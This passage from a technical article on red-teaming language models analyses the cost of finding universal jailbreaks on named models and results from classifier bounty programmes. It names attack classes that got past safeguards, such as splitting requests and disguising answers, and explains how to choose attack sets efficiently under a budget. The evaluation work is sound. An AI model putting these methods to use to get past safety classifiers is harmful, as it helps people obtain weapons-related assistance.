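The first stage took 240,000 attempts and should discard few good variants. By the binomial distribution, a variant with a true success rate of 75% in a domain passes 97% of the time, and one with a rate of 25% passes 11% of the time. The final stage includes the 32 requests from the earlier stages, which slightly favours variants that happened to suit them.

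| Target | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Average cost of each one found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | \$58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | \$278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | |

These counts are probably too low. The automated judge missed 23.6% of the responses that human reviewers considered successful and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If those rates applied to every variant, one would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to score the required 75%. In biology the judge missed a third of the successes, so a variant that worked on every request would score about 67% and fail. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology on any model, perhaps partly because of these misses. The miss rate can't be the same for every variant, though, because the expert's variants included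 ten universal biology jailbreaks on an older model, Grok 4.3.

The researchers couldn't measure the judge's miss rate for the Claude and GPT models, because reviewers found no true successes among the 200 responses they labelled from older versions. The judge could therefore miss successes on the strongest models without the validation detecting it.

FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as developers release new models, but the July results don't cover the models of November 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, covers some of them. It puts the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates aren't comparable with FAR.AI's counts, because getting a model to comply with one request is much easier than finding a variant that works on three quarters of the requests.

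### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI's headline figures are averages, calculated by dividing the money spent on random search against a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Multiplying each average by that number gives total spending of about \$3,650 for Grok 4.5 and \$5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The organisation's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), adds a figure of \$24 for Grok's cyber domain. It also describes the \$58 jailbreak as working in every domain tested. That is wrong, because the study's definition of a universal jailbreak requires success in only one domain, and the study found no universal biology jailbreak on Grok 4.5.

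A real attacker may need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding the first. They imagine an attacker who goes through the pool in random order, screens each variant on 8 requests, tests the survivors on 103, and stops at the first one that passes. The estimated cost has four factors:

$$\text{cost} = \bar c \;\times\; \bigl[8+\bar s\,(103-8)\bigr] \;\times\; \frac{V}{\sum_v w_v} \;\times\; \frac{N_{\text{ind}}}{N_{\text{eff}}}.$$

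1. **Price per attempt.** $\bar c$ is the average charge for sending one prompt and receiving the response.
2. **Attempts per variant.** $\bar s$ is the average chance of passing the screen. If it is 5%, the attacker needs an average of 12.75 attempts per variant instead of 103.
3. **Variants tried.** $V$ is the number of variants in the pool, and the weight $w_v$ is the chance that variant $v$ passes both tests, after a discount for marginal success rates. With the study's settings, a variant with a measured ASR of 80% has a weight of about 0.96. The weight falls to about 0.36 at 75% and 0.01 at 70%, so the sum is roughly the number of solid universal jailbreaks.
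4. **Redundancy factor.** $N_{\text{ind}}$ is the effective number if all the variants are treated as unrelated, and $N_{\text{eff}}$ takes their similarity into account. The similarity of two variants is the Jaccard overlap between their lists of components, leaving out any component that every variant has.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 variants are solid universal jailbreaks, 5% pass the screen, and an attempt costs 5 cents. The attacker would try 50 variants at 12.75 attempts each, which would cost about \$32. If the 20 jailbreaks have an effective number of 5, the redundancy factor is 4 and the estimate rises to \$128.

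A standard calculation gives 103 as the smallest sample size that should limit the chance of wrongly accepting a variant with a 75% success rate to 5%, while giving a variant with an 85% rate at least an 80% chance of acceptance. But under the formula, a variant needs only 78 successes to pass, and one with a true rate of 75% would reach that about half the time. The attacker would need a stricter pass mark to achieve the planned error rate.

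In domains where random search found a universal jailbreak, the formula gives a cost of \$102 to \$206 on Grok 4.5 and \$307 to \$581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Where it found none, the study gives a statistical lower bound of \$14,200. By average spending, cyber is Grok's cheapest domain, at \$24, but by the formula it is the most expensive of Grok's four broken domains, at \$206. The formula gives less credit to marginal variants and to similar ones. The published cost tables don't separate these two effects, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from the redundancy factor.

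Screening has the largest effect on the estimate. Without it, the median cost across domains rises from \$164 to \$925 for Grok 4.5 and from \$393 to \$3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The order of the models stays the same under every setting tested.

In one of their checks, the estimated cost falls as the threshold for a universal jailbreak rises, even though more reliable jailbreaks are rarer and should cost more to find. This is an artefact of the method, which requires far fewer test requests at high thresholds (25 at 90%, compared with 142 at 60%), so attackers shouldn't expect to benefit from it.

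### Similar jailbreaks don't make the first one harder to find

The redundancy factor raises the estimated cost when the working variants resemble one another. To check whether it should, take a pool of $N$ variants of which $M$ work, and put them in random order. The $M$ successes divide the $N-M$ failures into $M+1$ gaps, and all the gaps have the same expected length. The expected position of the first success is therefore

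$$1+\frac{N-M}{M+1} = \frac{N+1}{M+1}.$$

For the random pool, the expected position of the first working variant depends only on how many variants work, not on how similar they are to each other. It is about 16 on Grok 4.5 and 53 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Timm and colleagues justify the factor by comparing near-duplicates to a single, slightly larger needle in a haystack, which is harder to find than many scattered needles. This is true if the attacker searches the haystack one patch at a time. But the attacker they imagine draws variants at random, and is as likely to hit one of ten clumped needles as one of ten scattered ones.

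The table compares invented pools of 1,000 variants. Copies are separate variants that all work but share one idea.

| Working variants | Effective number | Variants tried, by the formula | Expected tries to find the first | Expected tries to find two distinct ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 unrelated | 2 | 500 | 334 | 667 |
| 10 unrelated | 10 | 100 | 91 | 182 |
| 9 copies and 1 unrelated | 1.2 | 820 | 91 | 510 |
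| 10 copies | 1 | 1,000 | 91 | Impossible |

The third pool is the first pool with eight failures replaced by copies of a working variant. The attacker finds a jailbreak in 91 tries instead of 334, but the formula's estimate rises from 500 to 820. A model could therefore appear safer because one of its weaknesses works in more forms.

The simple average is a better estimate of the cost of the first jailbreak. Random search on Grok 4.5 cost about \$3.65 per variant, so reaching the 16th variant would cost about \$57, close to the headline figure of \$58. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same calculation gives \$264, compared with a headline figure of \$278. These figures are for finding a jailbreak in any domain using FAR.AI's own three stages.

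The correction could still be useful for estimating a different cost, the average cost per distinct jailbreak. If every working variant has a weight of 1, the last two factors multiply to $V/N_{\text{eff}}$, and the formula gives the cost of testing the whole pool divided by the effective number of jailbreaks in it. This average is informative as long as copies haven't lowered the effective number in the way described above.

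Similarity also matters to an attacker who doesn't search at random. Suppose a pool has ten families of ten variants, and ten of the 100 variants work. An attacker who finishes one family before starting the next needs 5.5 tries on average to find a working variant if each family has one, but 46 if they are all in one family. Random order takes about 9 tries on average in both cases. If all ten working variants share a component that the attacker's toolkit lacks, the attacker would find none of them.

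Another reason to count distinct jailbreaks is that developers repair the weaknesses they exploit. If a repair stops one jailbreak and all its near-copies, the attacker has to find a distinct one, and the last column of the table shows how much longer that can take. But shared components only roughly predict which jailbreaks a repair will stop.

### What expert choice added

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's variants were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random variants. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert's variants also worked more often across three or more domains, whereas random search mostly found variants that were universal in a single domain.

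Timm and colleagues checked whether the expert had found new weaknesses by comparing the two pools' average success rates for each of the two models in each of the five domains. The rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means that the ten combinations of model and domain fall in the same order in both pools. They conclude that expert choice mainly improved attacks on weaknesses that random search had already found.

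The expert's choice of components supports this. The expert repeatedly used a small group that also raised success rates in the random pool, and left out others that had no effect or lowered them. A team could probably get much of the same benefit without an expert by running a random pool first, then building a second pool from the components that worked.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. If one model were weaker than the other in every domain, and the order of domains within each model were random, the expected rank correlation would still be 0.76. The comparison also uses averages for whole domains, so it couldn't detect a second weakness in a domain where random search already did well. Since both pools drew on the same 67 components, the expert couldn't invent a new technique. The result shows only that the two pools succeeded in the same places.

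The count of 385 may overstate the variety of the expert's jailbreaks. The expert reused the same few components, so these jailbreaks probably resemble one another more than the 63 random ones do. If, for illustration, the average similarity were 0.4 among the expert's jailbreaks and 0.2 among the random ones, the effective number would be 2.5 for the expert's 385 and 4.7 for the random 63. The pool with six times as many successes can easily have the lower effective number.

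The count also depends on one person's judgement. FAR.AI's confidence intervals for both pools treat the variants as independent, which is reasonable for random draws. But another expert might have chosen quite differently, and 500 variants from one person can't show how much that would change the result.

### Hours of human work

The dollar figures cover model calls and assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They leave out the time spent collecting the components, building the software and choosing the expert variants. For well-defended models, human time can be the largest cost.

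*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the larger tests. Anthropic used classifiers to block harmful prompts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and harmful responses from it, and offered up to \$15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants submitted 113 reports over two months. No reported jailbreak got answers to all ten questions in even half the detail that a model without safeguards gave.

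The researchers estimated the hours from usage logs. They divided time into fixed blocks, counted the blocks in which each participant used the system, and calibrated the totals against the hours participants reported in surveys. They estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, but warn that the self-reports may have made the estimate too high. The system was also unusually strict, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the hours don't measure how hard it would be to break a usable system.

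Anthropic then opened an improved version to the public for a week in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them using a clearly universal jailbreak.

The cost of this test depends heavily on the unit.

| Unit | Hours | Prize money |
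|---|---|---|
| Each exchange with the model | 44 seconds | \$0.18 |
| Each participant who passed all eight questions | 925 | \$13,750 |
| Each clearly universal jailbreak | 3,700 | \$55,000 |

Prize money understates the cost of the work, because almost all participants received nothing. In the earlier programme, Anthropic paid \$95,000 in total, or about \$20 per estimated hour, even though nobody found a universal jailbreak.

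Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) give newer figures for four versions of these defences in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They count a high-risk vulnerability whenever an attack gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. The result for the final version comes from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

| Defence | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries |
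|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final version, which also reads the model's activations | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

Testers found no universal jailbreak in the final version in more than 1,700 hours. Its vulnerability rate is the lowest, but one success is too few for a firm comparison. If it were no better than the separate classifiers, 198,000 queries would still produce at most one vulnerability about 12% of the time. The third defence in the table also shows that a bounty programme can miss universal jailbreaks. No participant found one jailbreak that answered all eight questions in full detail, but expert red-teamers outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks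 with substantial effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues also asked successful participants how long they had worked. Four attacks on the separate classifiers drew answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. The only such attack on the combined classifier took 100 hours. These times exclude participants who found nothing, so they are much shorter than the total hours spent per success. In the public test, participants spent a combined 3,700 hours and found one universal jailbreak.

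Search times quoted for other models need the same check. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, says the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. That is a large improvement, but the time a skilled team spends on a successful search can't be compared directly with the total hours of a public competition.

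Calculating the number of queries per distinct weakness requires deciding which successes share a cause. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the separate classifiers, one for every 53,000 queries. Cunningham and colleagues describe two classes of attack that got past this defence: splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, and disguising the answer so it looks harmless without the prompt. If all 13 vulnerabilities belonged to those two classes, testers used about 350,000 queries for each class. Anthropic tried to stop both classes with one change, a classifier that reads the prompt and response together, and the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities fell by about half.

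## Choosing attacks for a fixed budget

Once a team has estimated what each attack costs, it can decide which ones to run. Let $w_j$ be the weight of behaviour $j$, which is larger for more serious harms, let $c_i$ be the cost of running attack $i$ on the whole test set, and let $b$ be the budget. The team wants the set of attacks $S$ with the highest weighted union coverage that it can afford:

$$F(S)=\frac{\text{total weight of the behaviours that } S \text{ breaks}}{\text{total weight of all behaviours}}, \qquad \sum_{i\in S}c_i\le b.$$

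If all the weights are equal, this is ordinary union coverage. With four attacks, the team can check all 15 possible sets by hand. With 30 attacks, there are more than a billion sets, so most teams use a shortcut.

### Why each added attack is worth less

The shortcut relies on the fact that an attack never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. The proof is short:

1. Take a set of attacks $S$, a larger set $T$ that contains all of $S$, and a new attack $a$.
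2. The marginal gain of $a$ after $T$ is the weight of the behaviours that $a$ breaks and nothing in $T$ breaks.
3. If nothing in $T$ breaks a behaviour, nothing in $S$ breaks it either, because every attack in $S$ is also in $T$.
4. Every behaviour that counts towards the gain after $T$ therefore also counts towards the gain after $S$. No weight is negative, so the gain after $S$ is at least as large.

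Mathematicians call this property submodularity. It is why D's gain in the running example fell from 8 behaviours after A alone to 5 after A and C.

The proof assumes that an attack's successes don't depend on which other attacks the team runs. This is true of separate runs saved in one outcome table. The assumption fails if one attack builds on another. For example, a team might put an encoded request inside a story and break behaviours that neither technique breaks alone. The simplest solution is to list the combination as another attack with its own cost.

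### The greedy method and its mistake

The greedy method repeatedly picks the attack with the largest marginal gain per dollar, among those the team can still afford. Suppose A and B cost \$100 each, C costs \$300, D costs \$1,200, and the budget is \$1,600. The table shows each attack's gain in behaviours per \$100.

| Step | A | B | C | D | Choice | Total spent | Behaviours broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
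| 1 | 42 | 40 | 7.7 | 1.7 | A | \$100 | 42 |
| 2 | | 2 | 5 | 0.7 | C | \$400 | 57 |
| 3 | | 2 | | 0.4 | B | \$500 | 59 |
| 4 | | | | Too expensive | None | \$500 | 59 |

The team now has \$1,100 left and can't afford D. If it had skipped B, it could have bought A, C and D for exactly \$1,600 and broken 62 behaviours. Greedy selection picked B because it added two behaviours for \$100, a better rate than D's five for \$1,200.

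Here the mistake loses only three behaviours, but it can lose many more. Suppose the budget is \$100, one attack breaks 1 behaviour for \$1, and another breaks 90 for \$100. Greedy selection picks the \$1 attack first because it breaks more behaviours per dollar, and the remaining \$99 is too little to buy the other attack.

The remedy is to compare the greedy result with other sets that fit the budget. This comparison uses only the saved outcome table, so it requires no new attack runs. Several selection methods are proven to achieve at least a known share of the best coverage possible within the full budget.

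| Method | Guaranteed share | Behaviours broken in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy alone | None | 59 |
| Greedy or the best single attack, whichever covers more | 43% | 59 |
| The greedy set at each step, plus the best attack that still fits | 50% | 62 |
| Every set of up to two attacks, each extended by greedy | 63% | 62 |
| Every affordable set | 100% | 62 |

The figure for the second method comes from Baliga, Xie and Byju (2026), *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization has approximation ratio exactly β⋆≈0.42944*, which settled a question that had been open for about four decades. That method makes no difference in the example, because the best single attack is A, with 42. The third method, from Yaroslavtsev, Zhou and Avdiukhin (2019), *"Bring Your Own Greedy"+Max*, finds the best set in the example because it tries adding D after A and C. The fourth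 comes from Kulik, Schwartz and Shachnai (2021), *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy*. For 30 attacks it has 466 starting sets, which a computer can extend almost instantly.

Baliga and colleagues also advise that when the attack with the best rate would exceed the remaining budget, the program should skip it and continue down the list. If it stops there instead, the guarantee for the second method falls from 43% to 36%. The worst cases arise only when the greedy method leaves out an attack that would use about 44% of the budget or more. If no attack uses more than a tenth of the budget, the greedy method alone reaches at least 59% of the best coverage.

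The team can also save money by running each attack only on the behaviours that earlier attacks failed to break. Suppose the costs are spread evenly, so that A and B cost \$1 per behaviour, C costs \$3 and D costs \$12. The team could run A on all 100 behaviours, C on the 58 that A fails to break, B on the remaining 43, and D on the last 41. That costs \$809 and breaks all 64 behaviours that the suite can break. The skipped runs make overlap impossible to measure, so this approach suits a routine test better than a study of the attacks. It also saves little on an attack whose main cost is a long search for one prompt to use on every behaviour.

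Running an attack a second time is also an option. If C's rerun agreement is 0.6, repeating it should break about 7 behaviours that it missed the first time. If these are spread evenly over the behaviours it missed, about 4 would be ones that A and B also missed. Running A and B once and C twice would cost \$800 and break about 63 behaviours, slightly more than A, C and D break for twice the money.

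### What 1 − 1/e promises

People often say that greedy selection achieves at least $1-1/e$, or 63%, of the best possible coverage. For attacks with unequal costs, this is true only at the amount that greedy has actually spent. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, give a proof along these lines:

1. Let $T$ be the amount greedy ends up spending, and $U$ the highest coverage that any set costing at most $T$ can reach. Partway through, greedy has reached coverage $G$.
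2. Adding the whole of that best set would raise coverage to at least $U$. Its attacks therefore add at least $U-G$ between them, at a cost of at most $T$.
3. Because of diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least as much. At least one of them must therefore gain $(U-G)/T$ or more per dollar.
4. Greedy picks an attack with at least that rate. If the attack costs $t$, the gap between $G$ and $U$ shrinks to at most $1-t/T$ of its previous size, which is no more than $e^{-t/T}$.
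5. When the costs add up to $T$, the gap is at most $U/e$, so greedy has reached at least $(1-1/e)\,U$.

Step 4 holds only if greedy selection hasn't yet skipped a better attack because it was too expensive. In the running example, greedy selection spent \$500 before that happened. The most behaviours any set of attacks can break for \$500 is 59, so the theorem guarantees at least 63% of that, or about 37. Greedy selection broke 59. The theorem guarantees nothing about how greedy selection compares with the best set for \$1,600.

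If every attack uses the same share of the budget, the greedy method can use the whole budget, and its guarantee applies to the full amount. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) attributes this result to Nemhauser and colleagues in 1978. Kulik and colleagues note that no polynomial-time method can guarantee more on coverage problems unless P = NP. The 2026 survey also covers cases where diminishing returns hold only approximately. If the individual gains from any group of attacks add up to at least a fraction $\gamma$ of their joint gain, the guarantee becomes $1-e^{-\gamma}$, or 39% when $\gamma$ is a half.

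All these guarantees are worst-case bounds, and greedy selection usually does much better. They also assume the outcome table is exact, so they don't account for a judge that wrongly credits an attack with successes, or for a new model on which the old results don't hold.

### Four complementary attacks on image classifiers

Researchers who test image classifiers have been choosing sets of attacks for longer than language-model red teams have. They usually measure robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under attack, so a stronger test gives a lower figure. By 2020, many published defences had looked strong only because their developers had tested them weakly, often with a single attack, projected gradient descent, which changes an image in small steps along the gradient of the model's error.

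Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack, which counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. They ran it with the same settings on more than 50 models from recent papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of the 49 models with no random component, and the drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. The drop also exceeded 10 points in seven of nine further tests of defences that use randomness.

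The four attacks complement each other because they fail for different reasons. One follows the gradient of cross-entropy, a standard measure of error. If a model gives its answer a probability very close to 1, this gradient rounds to zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large number can cause this without changing any classifications. Another attack replaces cross-entropy with a ratio of differences between scores, which the multiplication doesn't affect. FAB looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the answer. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help, so it doesn't need gradients.

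Four of the defences, all tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, show how much this matters. The figures are robust accuracy in per cent.

| Pattern | No attack | Cross-entropy | Ratio | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attack does nearly everything | 89.7 | 61.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 66.6 | 59.5 |
| Cross-entropy fails | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| Attacks break different images | 92.8 | 59.1 | 33.6 | 31.2 | 64.2 | 29.4 |
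| FAB fails | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

The top row is by far the most common pattern. The largest group of tests covers 25 CIFAR-10 models. On 19 of them, adding the other three attacks to the ratio attack lowered robust accuracy by at most another 0.3 points, so those three were almost completely redundant by marginal gain.

A team that chose its attacks on those 19 models would probably have kept only the ratio attack. On the model in the bottom row, it would then have reported a robust accuracy of 32.3% instead of 18.5%. It would also have missed Square Attack, which was the best or tied for best on all nine handwritten-digit models. The extra attacks add nothing in most cases and a great deal in a few, so an average over past models can make them look worthless.

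### Building the set automatically

Croce and Hein chose their four attacks by expert judgement. Liu and colleagues automated the choice with AutoAE, which starts with 11 candidate attacks and eight possible running times for each. It repeatedly adds the attack and running time that break the most new images per extra step of computation. They built one set for each of two measures of how much an image is changed, using 5,000 training images and one model per set, with a limit of 1,000 steps each. After they removed shorter runs of attacks that also appeared in longer form, one set contained four attacks and the other three.

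Liu and colleagues deliberately built the sets using models that were not the strongest available, ranking 49th and 14th on their leaderboards. They then ran the sets unchanged on 45 of the top defences. In 29 cases they found a lower robust accuracy than anyone had before, and in all but one the sets did at least as well as the earlier sets of attacks.

However, most of the improvements are tiny. In 22 of the 29 cases the difference is below 0.1 percentage points, or fewer than 10 of the 10,000 test images, and only two differences exceed one point. The better evidence for greedy selection is that attack sets built on two older models kept working on stronger ones without adjustment.

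Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can get stuck because it only adds attacks. They suggest also letting it delete and exchange them. In the running example, exchanging B for D would repair the greedy choice. They also warn that the method may choose poorly if the candidates are too alike, or if the model used for selection is so weak that good and bad sets both break it.

### Where fixed sets fall short

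The AutoAttack paper describes the method as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fixed set of attacks doesn't show how far its result is from the worst case. A high robust accuracy could therefore mean either a strong defence or a weak test. A fixed set also takes a fixed amount of compute, so a team can't shrink it to fit a smaller budget or use a larger budget to get a better answer.

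Rankings also depend on the test conditions. AutoAttack normally allows changes to the input up to one chosen size. When Scionis and colleagues varied that size, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking under one way of measuring size. Language-model suites involve similar choices, such as the number of attempts per behaviour, and their rankings can depend on them just as much.

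One result in the AutoAE paper suggests that a fixed set of attacks could miss a great deal. If replicated, it would be a strong argument for choosing attacks separately for each target. When Liu and colleagues built a new set on the top-ranked defence itself, robust accuracy fell to 46.3%, compared with 66.5% for their general set. The figure needs replication before anyone relies on it, because both sets drew on the same candidate attacks, and the general set and AutoAttack agree to within 0.1 points on that defence.

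### Severity weights

With equal weights, an answer that helps someone build a weapon counts the same as a rude joke. Unequal weights can change which attacks greedy picks. In the running example, after A and C, each new behaviour costs \$50 through B and \$240 through D. If each of the five behaviours that D would add counts more than 4.8 times as much as an ordinary one, D has the better rate, and greedy picks A, C and D on its own.

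The team should therefore set the weights before it sees the results, because afterwards it could choose weights to justify almost any set of attacks. It can also halve and double the weights to see whether its choice of attacks changes, and report the unweighted coverage. If the judge records one false success on a behaviour with a weight of 10, this distorts the result as much as ten false successes on ordinary behaviours, so people should check the heavily weighted successes by hand.

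Responses to the same request also vary in how harmful they are. A team can account for this by scoring each response and counting, for each behaviour, the highest score among the chosen attacks. Returns still diminish, because a new attack adds only the amount by which it beats the highest score so far.

### Choosing on some models and checking on others

A team that uses old results to choose attacks for a new model can choose badly, because some attacks will have done well by luck and some will have exploited weaknesses that the new model doesn't share.

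Luck matters most when there are many attacks and few trials. Suppose 20 attacks each have a true success rate of 30%, and the team tries each one on ten behaviours. There is a 96% chance that at least one attack breaks five or more, which would put its measured success rate at 50% or higher. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) gives a related example on Llama-3.1-70B, in which a short trial favours an encoding attack that isn't the best one overall. The example comes from a deliberate search for an order of requests that would have this effect, so it shows only that such mistakes can happen, not how often they do.

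To reduce dependence on one target, a team can choose the set with the highest average coverage over several past models. An average of functions with diminishing returns also has diminishing returns, so the greedy method still works. In the running example, A breaks an average of 24 behaviours and B breaks 35 across the original model and the one trained to refuse A. The greedy method therefore picks B first, after which A adds only 2.5 behaviours on average. A team may prefer to maximise coverage on the model where it is lowest, because an average can hide poor coverage on one model. Diminishing returns no longer hold in that case, so the greedy guarantee doesn't apply.

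The resulting set still needs testing on models that weren't used to choose it. Scionis and colleagues used 17 image classifiers to divide a fixed number of queries among attacks, always giving more to the attack with the largest improvement per query, and then tested the result on 13 others. They scored each set by how close it came to running every attack in their pool at full length. Average scores on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 percentage points. With the largest budget, the new sets matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 held-out models under one measure of image change, on 12 under another and on 10 under a third.

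That is a good result, but the test was fairly easy. The held-out models came from the same sources as the others, and under those three measures even the smallest sets scored above 96% on every held-out model, which left very little room for a gap.

A set of attacks that does well on held-out models may still do badly on a held-out safeguard. In *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming*, trying attacks in a fixed order, ranked by past success, worked on 77% of requests within five attempts on GPT-5.2 alone, but on only 19% once a guard model screened the conversation. The attack with the best past record fell out of the top ten, while another rose from seventh place to first.

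For a red-teaming suite, a reasonable check goes as follows:

1. Hold out whole groups of targets, such as all the models from one developer, all the recent models, or all those with a guard model. A random split would put close relatives on both sides.
2. Hold out some behaviours as well, in case the set suits only particular requests.
3. Choose the attacks using only the remaining results.
4. On the held-out targets, compare the set's coverage with that of the full suite, of random sets at the same cost, and of the best set that the team could have chosen with hindsight.
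5. Look at the worst target as well as the average.
6. If the team changes the set after seeing these results, use new targets for the next check.

Teams can easily forget to compare the chosen set of attacks with random sets. If 20 random sets cover nearly as much as the chosen one, either the attacks are interchangeable on those targets or the targets are too weak to reveal differences between them.

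### A reserve for new attacks and human testers

Greedy selection never picks an attack that nobody has run, because that attack has no measured gain. This is a serious weakness, as the history of one defence against prompt injection shows. According to *AutoPI* (2026), SecAlign's developers trained it on two simple types of attack and reported that it also resisted stronger, unseen ones. Attackers who could adapt to the defence later broke its successor.

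For attacks already in the library, a team can mix exploration into the main run. The scheduling study tried a method called Thompson sampling, which works like this:

1. For each attack, keep a tally of successes and failures, starting with a few imaginary results that match its past success rate.
2. Before each request, draw a plausible success rate for every attack from the range that its tally allows. An attack with few results has a wide range, so it sometimes draws a high number.
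3. Run the attacks in order of the numbers drawn, and stop at the first success or after five attempts.
4. Add the results to the tallies and go on to the next request.

Behind the guard model, this method broke 25.4% of requests, compared with 19% for the fixed order. A version that also asked a language model which attacks suited each request broke 34.6%, compared with 28% for the same language model without feedback. With no past results, Thompson sampling broke 64% of the 100 requests on GPT-5.2 alone, while a random order broke 19%.

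Exploration lowers the success rate when the old ranking is still good. On Gemma-4-26B without added defences, the fixed order succeeded on the first attempt 59% of the time, compared with 49.8% for Thompson sampling. After five attempts, the rates were 90% and 87%. This seems a small loss in exchange for protection against an outdated ranking, at least when each request gets several attempts.

These methods can't find an attack that isn't in the library. Before buying known attacks, a team needs to set aside money for people or programs to write new ones. How much to set aside depends partly on what known attacks cost per new behaviour. In the running example, A costs about \$2.40 per new behaviour, C costs \$20, B costs \$50 and D costs \$240. D's five new behaviours would cost \$1,200, which is hard to justify if the same money would pay for a day or two of a skilled tester's time.

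Suppose the team reserves a fifth of its \$1,600. It can no longer afford A, C and D together, so its best choice is A, B and C for \$500. It gives up three known behaviours but has \$1,100 left for new work. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the testers find, but a new technique can be useful on every later model, whereas the three extra behaviours matter only for this one.

Human testers try different numbers of prompts on different requests, so the team should turn each of their findings into a variant with fixed settings and run it on the whole test set before adding the results to the outcome table. The team can then measure the variant's marginal gain, and greedy selection can include it next time.

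### When one serious failure is enough

The best choice of attacks depends on how they will be used. Hu and colleagues suggest prioritizing coverage when looking for risks, variety when producing training data, and prompts that real users might write when estimating how often a product will fail in use. *AutoPI* cites an experiment that shows why training data needs variety. Training a model on additional attacks that clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unseen attack family from 25.7% to 30.7%.

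If the set's value depends on retraining a model, the team can't read it from an outcome table. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) states that greedy selection of $k$ attacks from $n$ takes $nk-k(k-1)/2$ evaluations. Choosing 5 from 30 takes 140. The paper also describes an alternative that takes less compute, which is to train a program on a sample of sets to predict a set's value.

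The best set of attacks changes most when one serious failure is enough to decide an outcome, such as delaying a release. Breaking a second behaviour on the same model then has no effect on the decision. The team needs attacks that will find at least one serious failure on the next model, so it should choose the set that found one on the most past models, rather than the set that broke the most behaviours.

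Suppose the team has tested 20 past models, and A found a serious failure on 12 of them. Of the other eight, B found a serious failure on five, C on none, and D on two, one of which was also among B's five.

| Set | Cost | Behaviours broken on the original model, of 100 | Past models with a serious failure, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | \$200 | 44 | 17 |
| A, B, C | \$500 | 59 | 17 |
| A, B, D | \$1,400 | 52 | 18 |
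| A, C, D | \$1,600 | 62 | 14 |

The set of attacks with the best coverage is the worst in the table for finding at least one failure. B adds almost nothing to A on the original model, but it is the most valuable addition to A across models because it often works where A fails. C breaks many behaviours that A misses, but only on models that A has already broken. A and B together find a serious failure on 17 of the 20 models for an eighth of the full budget. Adding D costs \$1,200 and raises that number to only 18.

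The same greedy method works here, with past models as the items to cover. Order matters more than before, because the team stops as soon as it succeeds. Liu and colleagues also show that, with an unlimited budget, the greedy order costs on average at most four times as much as the best possible order. In the example, the team would run A first and B only if A found nothing. It would also begin each run with the most serious behaviours and spend the savings on having an expert confirm that the failure is real.

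## Stating what a suite covers

People use the word "coverage" for at least four different claims about an attack suite, and good evidence for one can be no evidence for another.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques tried | "We ran attacks from 20 families" | A list of the variants, and proof that each one works on some model | Other variants in the same families |
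| Behaviours tested | "We tested 264 requests in eleven categories of harm" | The requests, and how the team chose them | Requests that aren't on the list |
| Known weaknesses found | "The suite found 9 of the 10 weaknesses that another team had found" | A list made without using the suite | Weaknesses on nobody's list |
| Chance that the next attack succeeds | "Fewer than 0.3% of the attacks in this pool work" | Random draws from a defined pool | Attacks from outside the pool |

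None of these is union coverage, which describes the model's weakness rather than the thoroughness of the testing.

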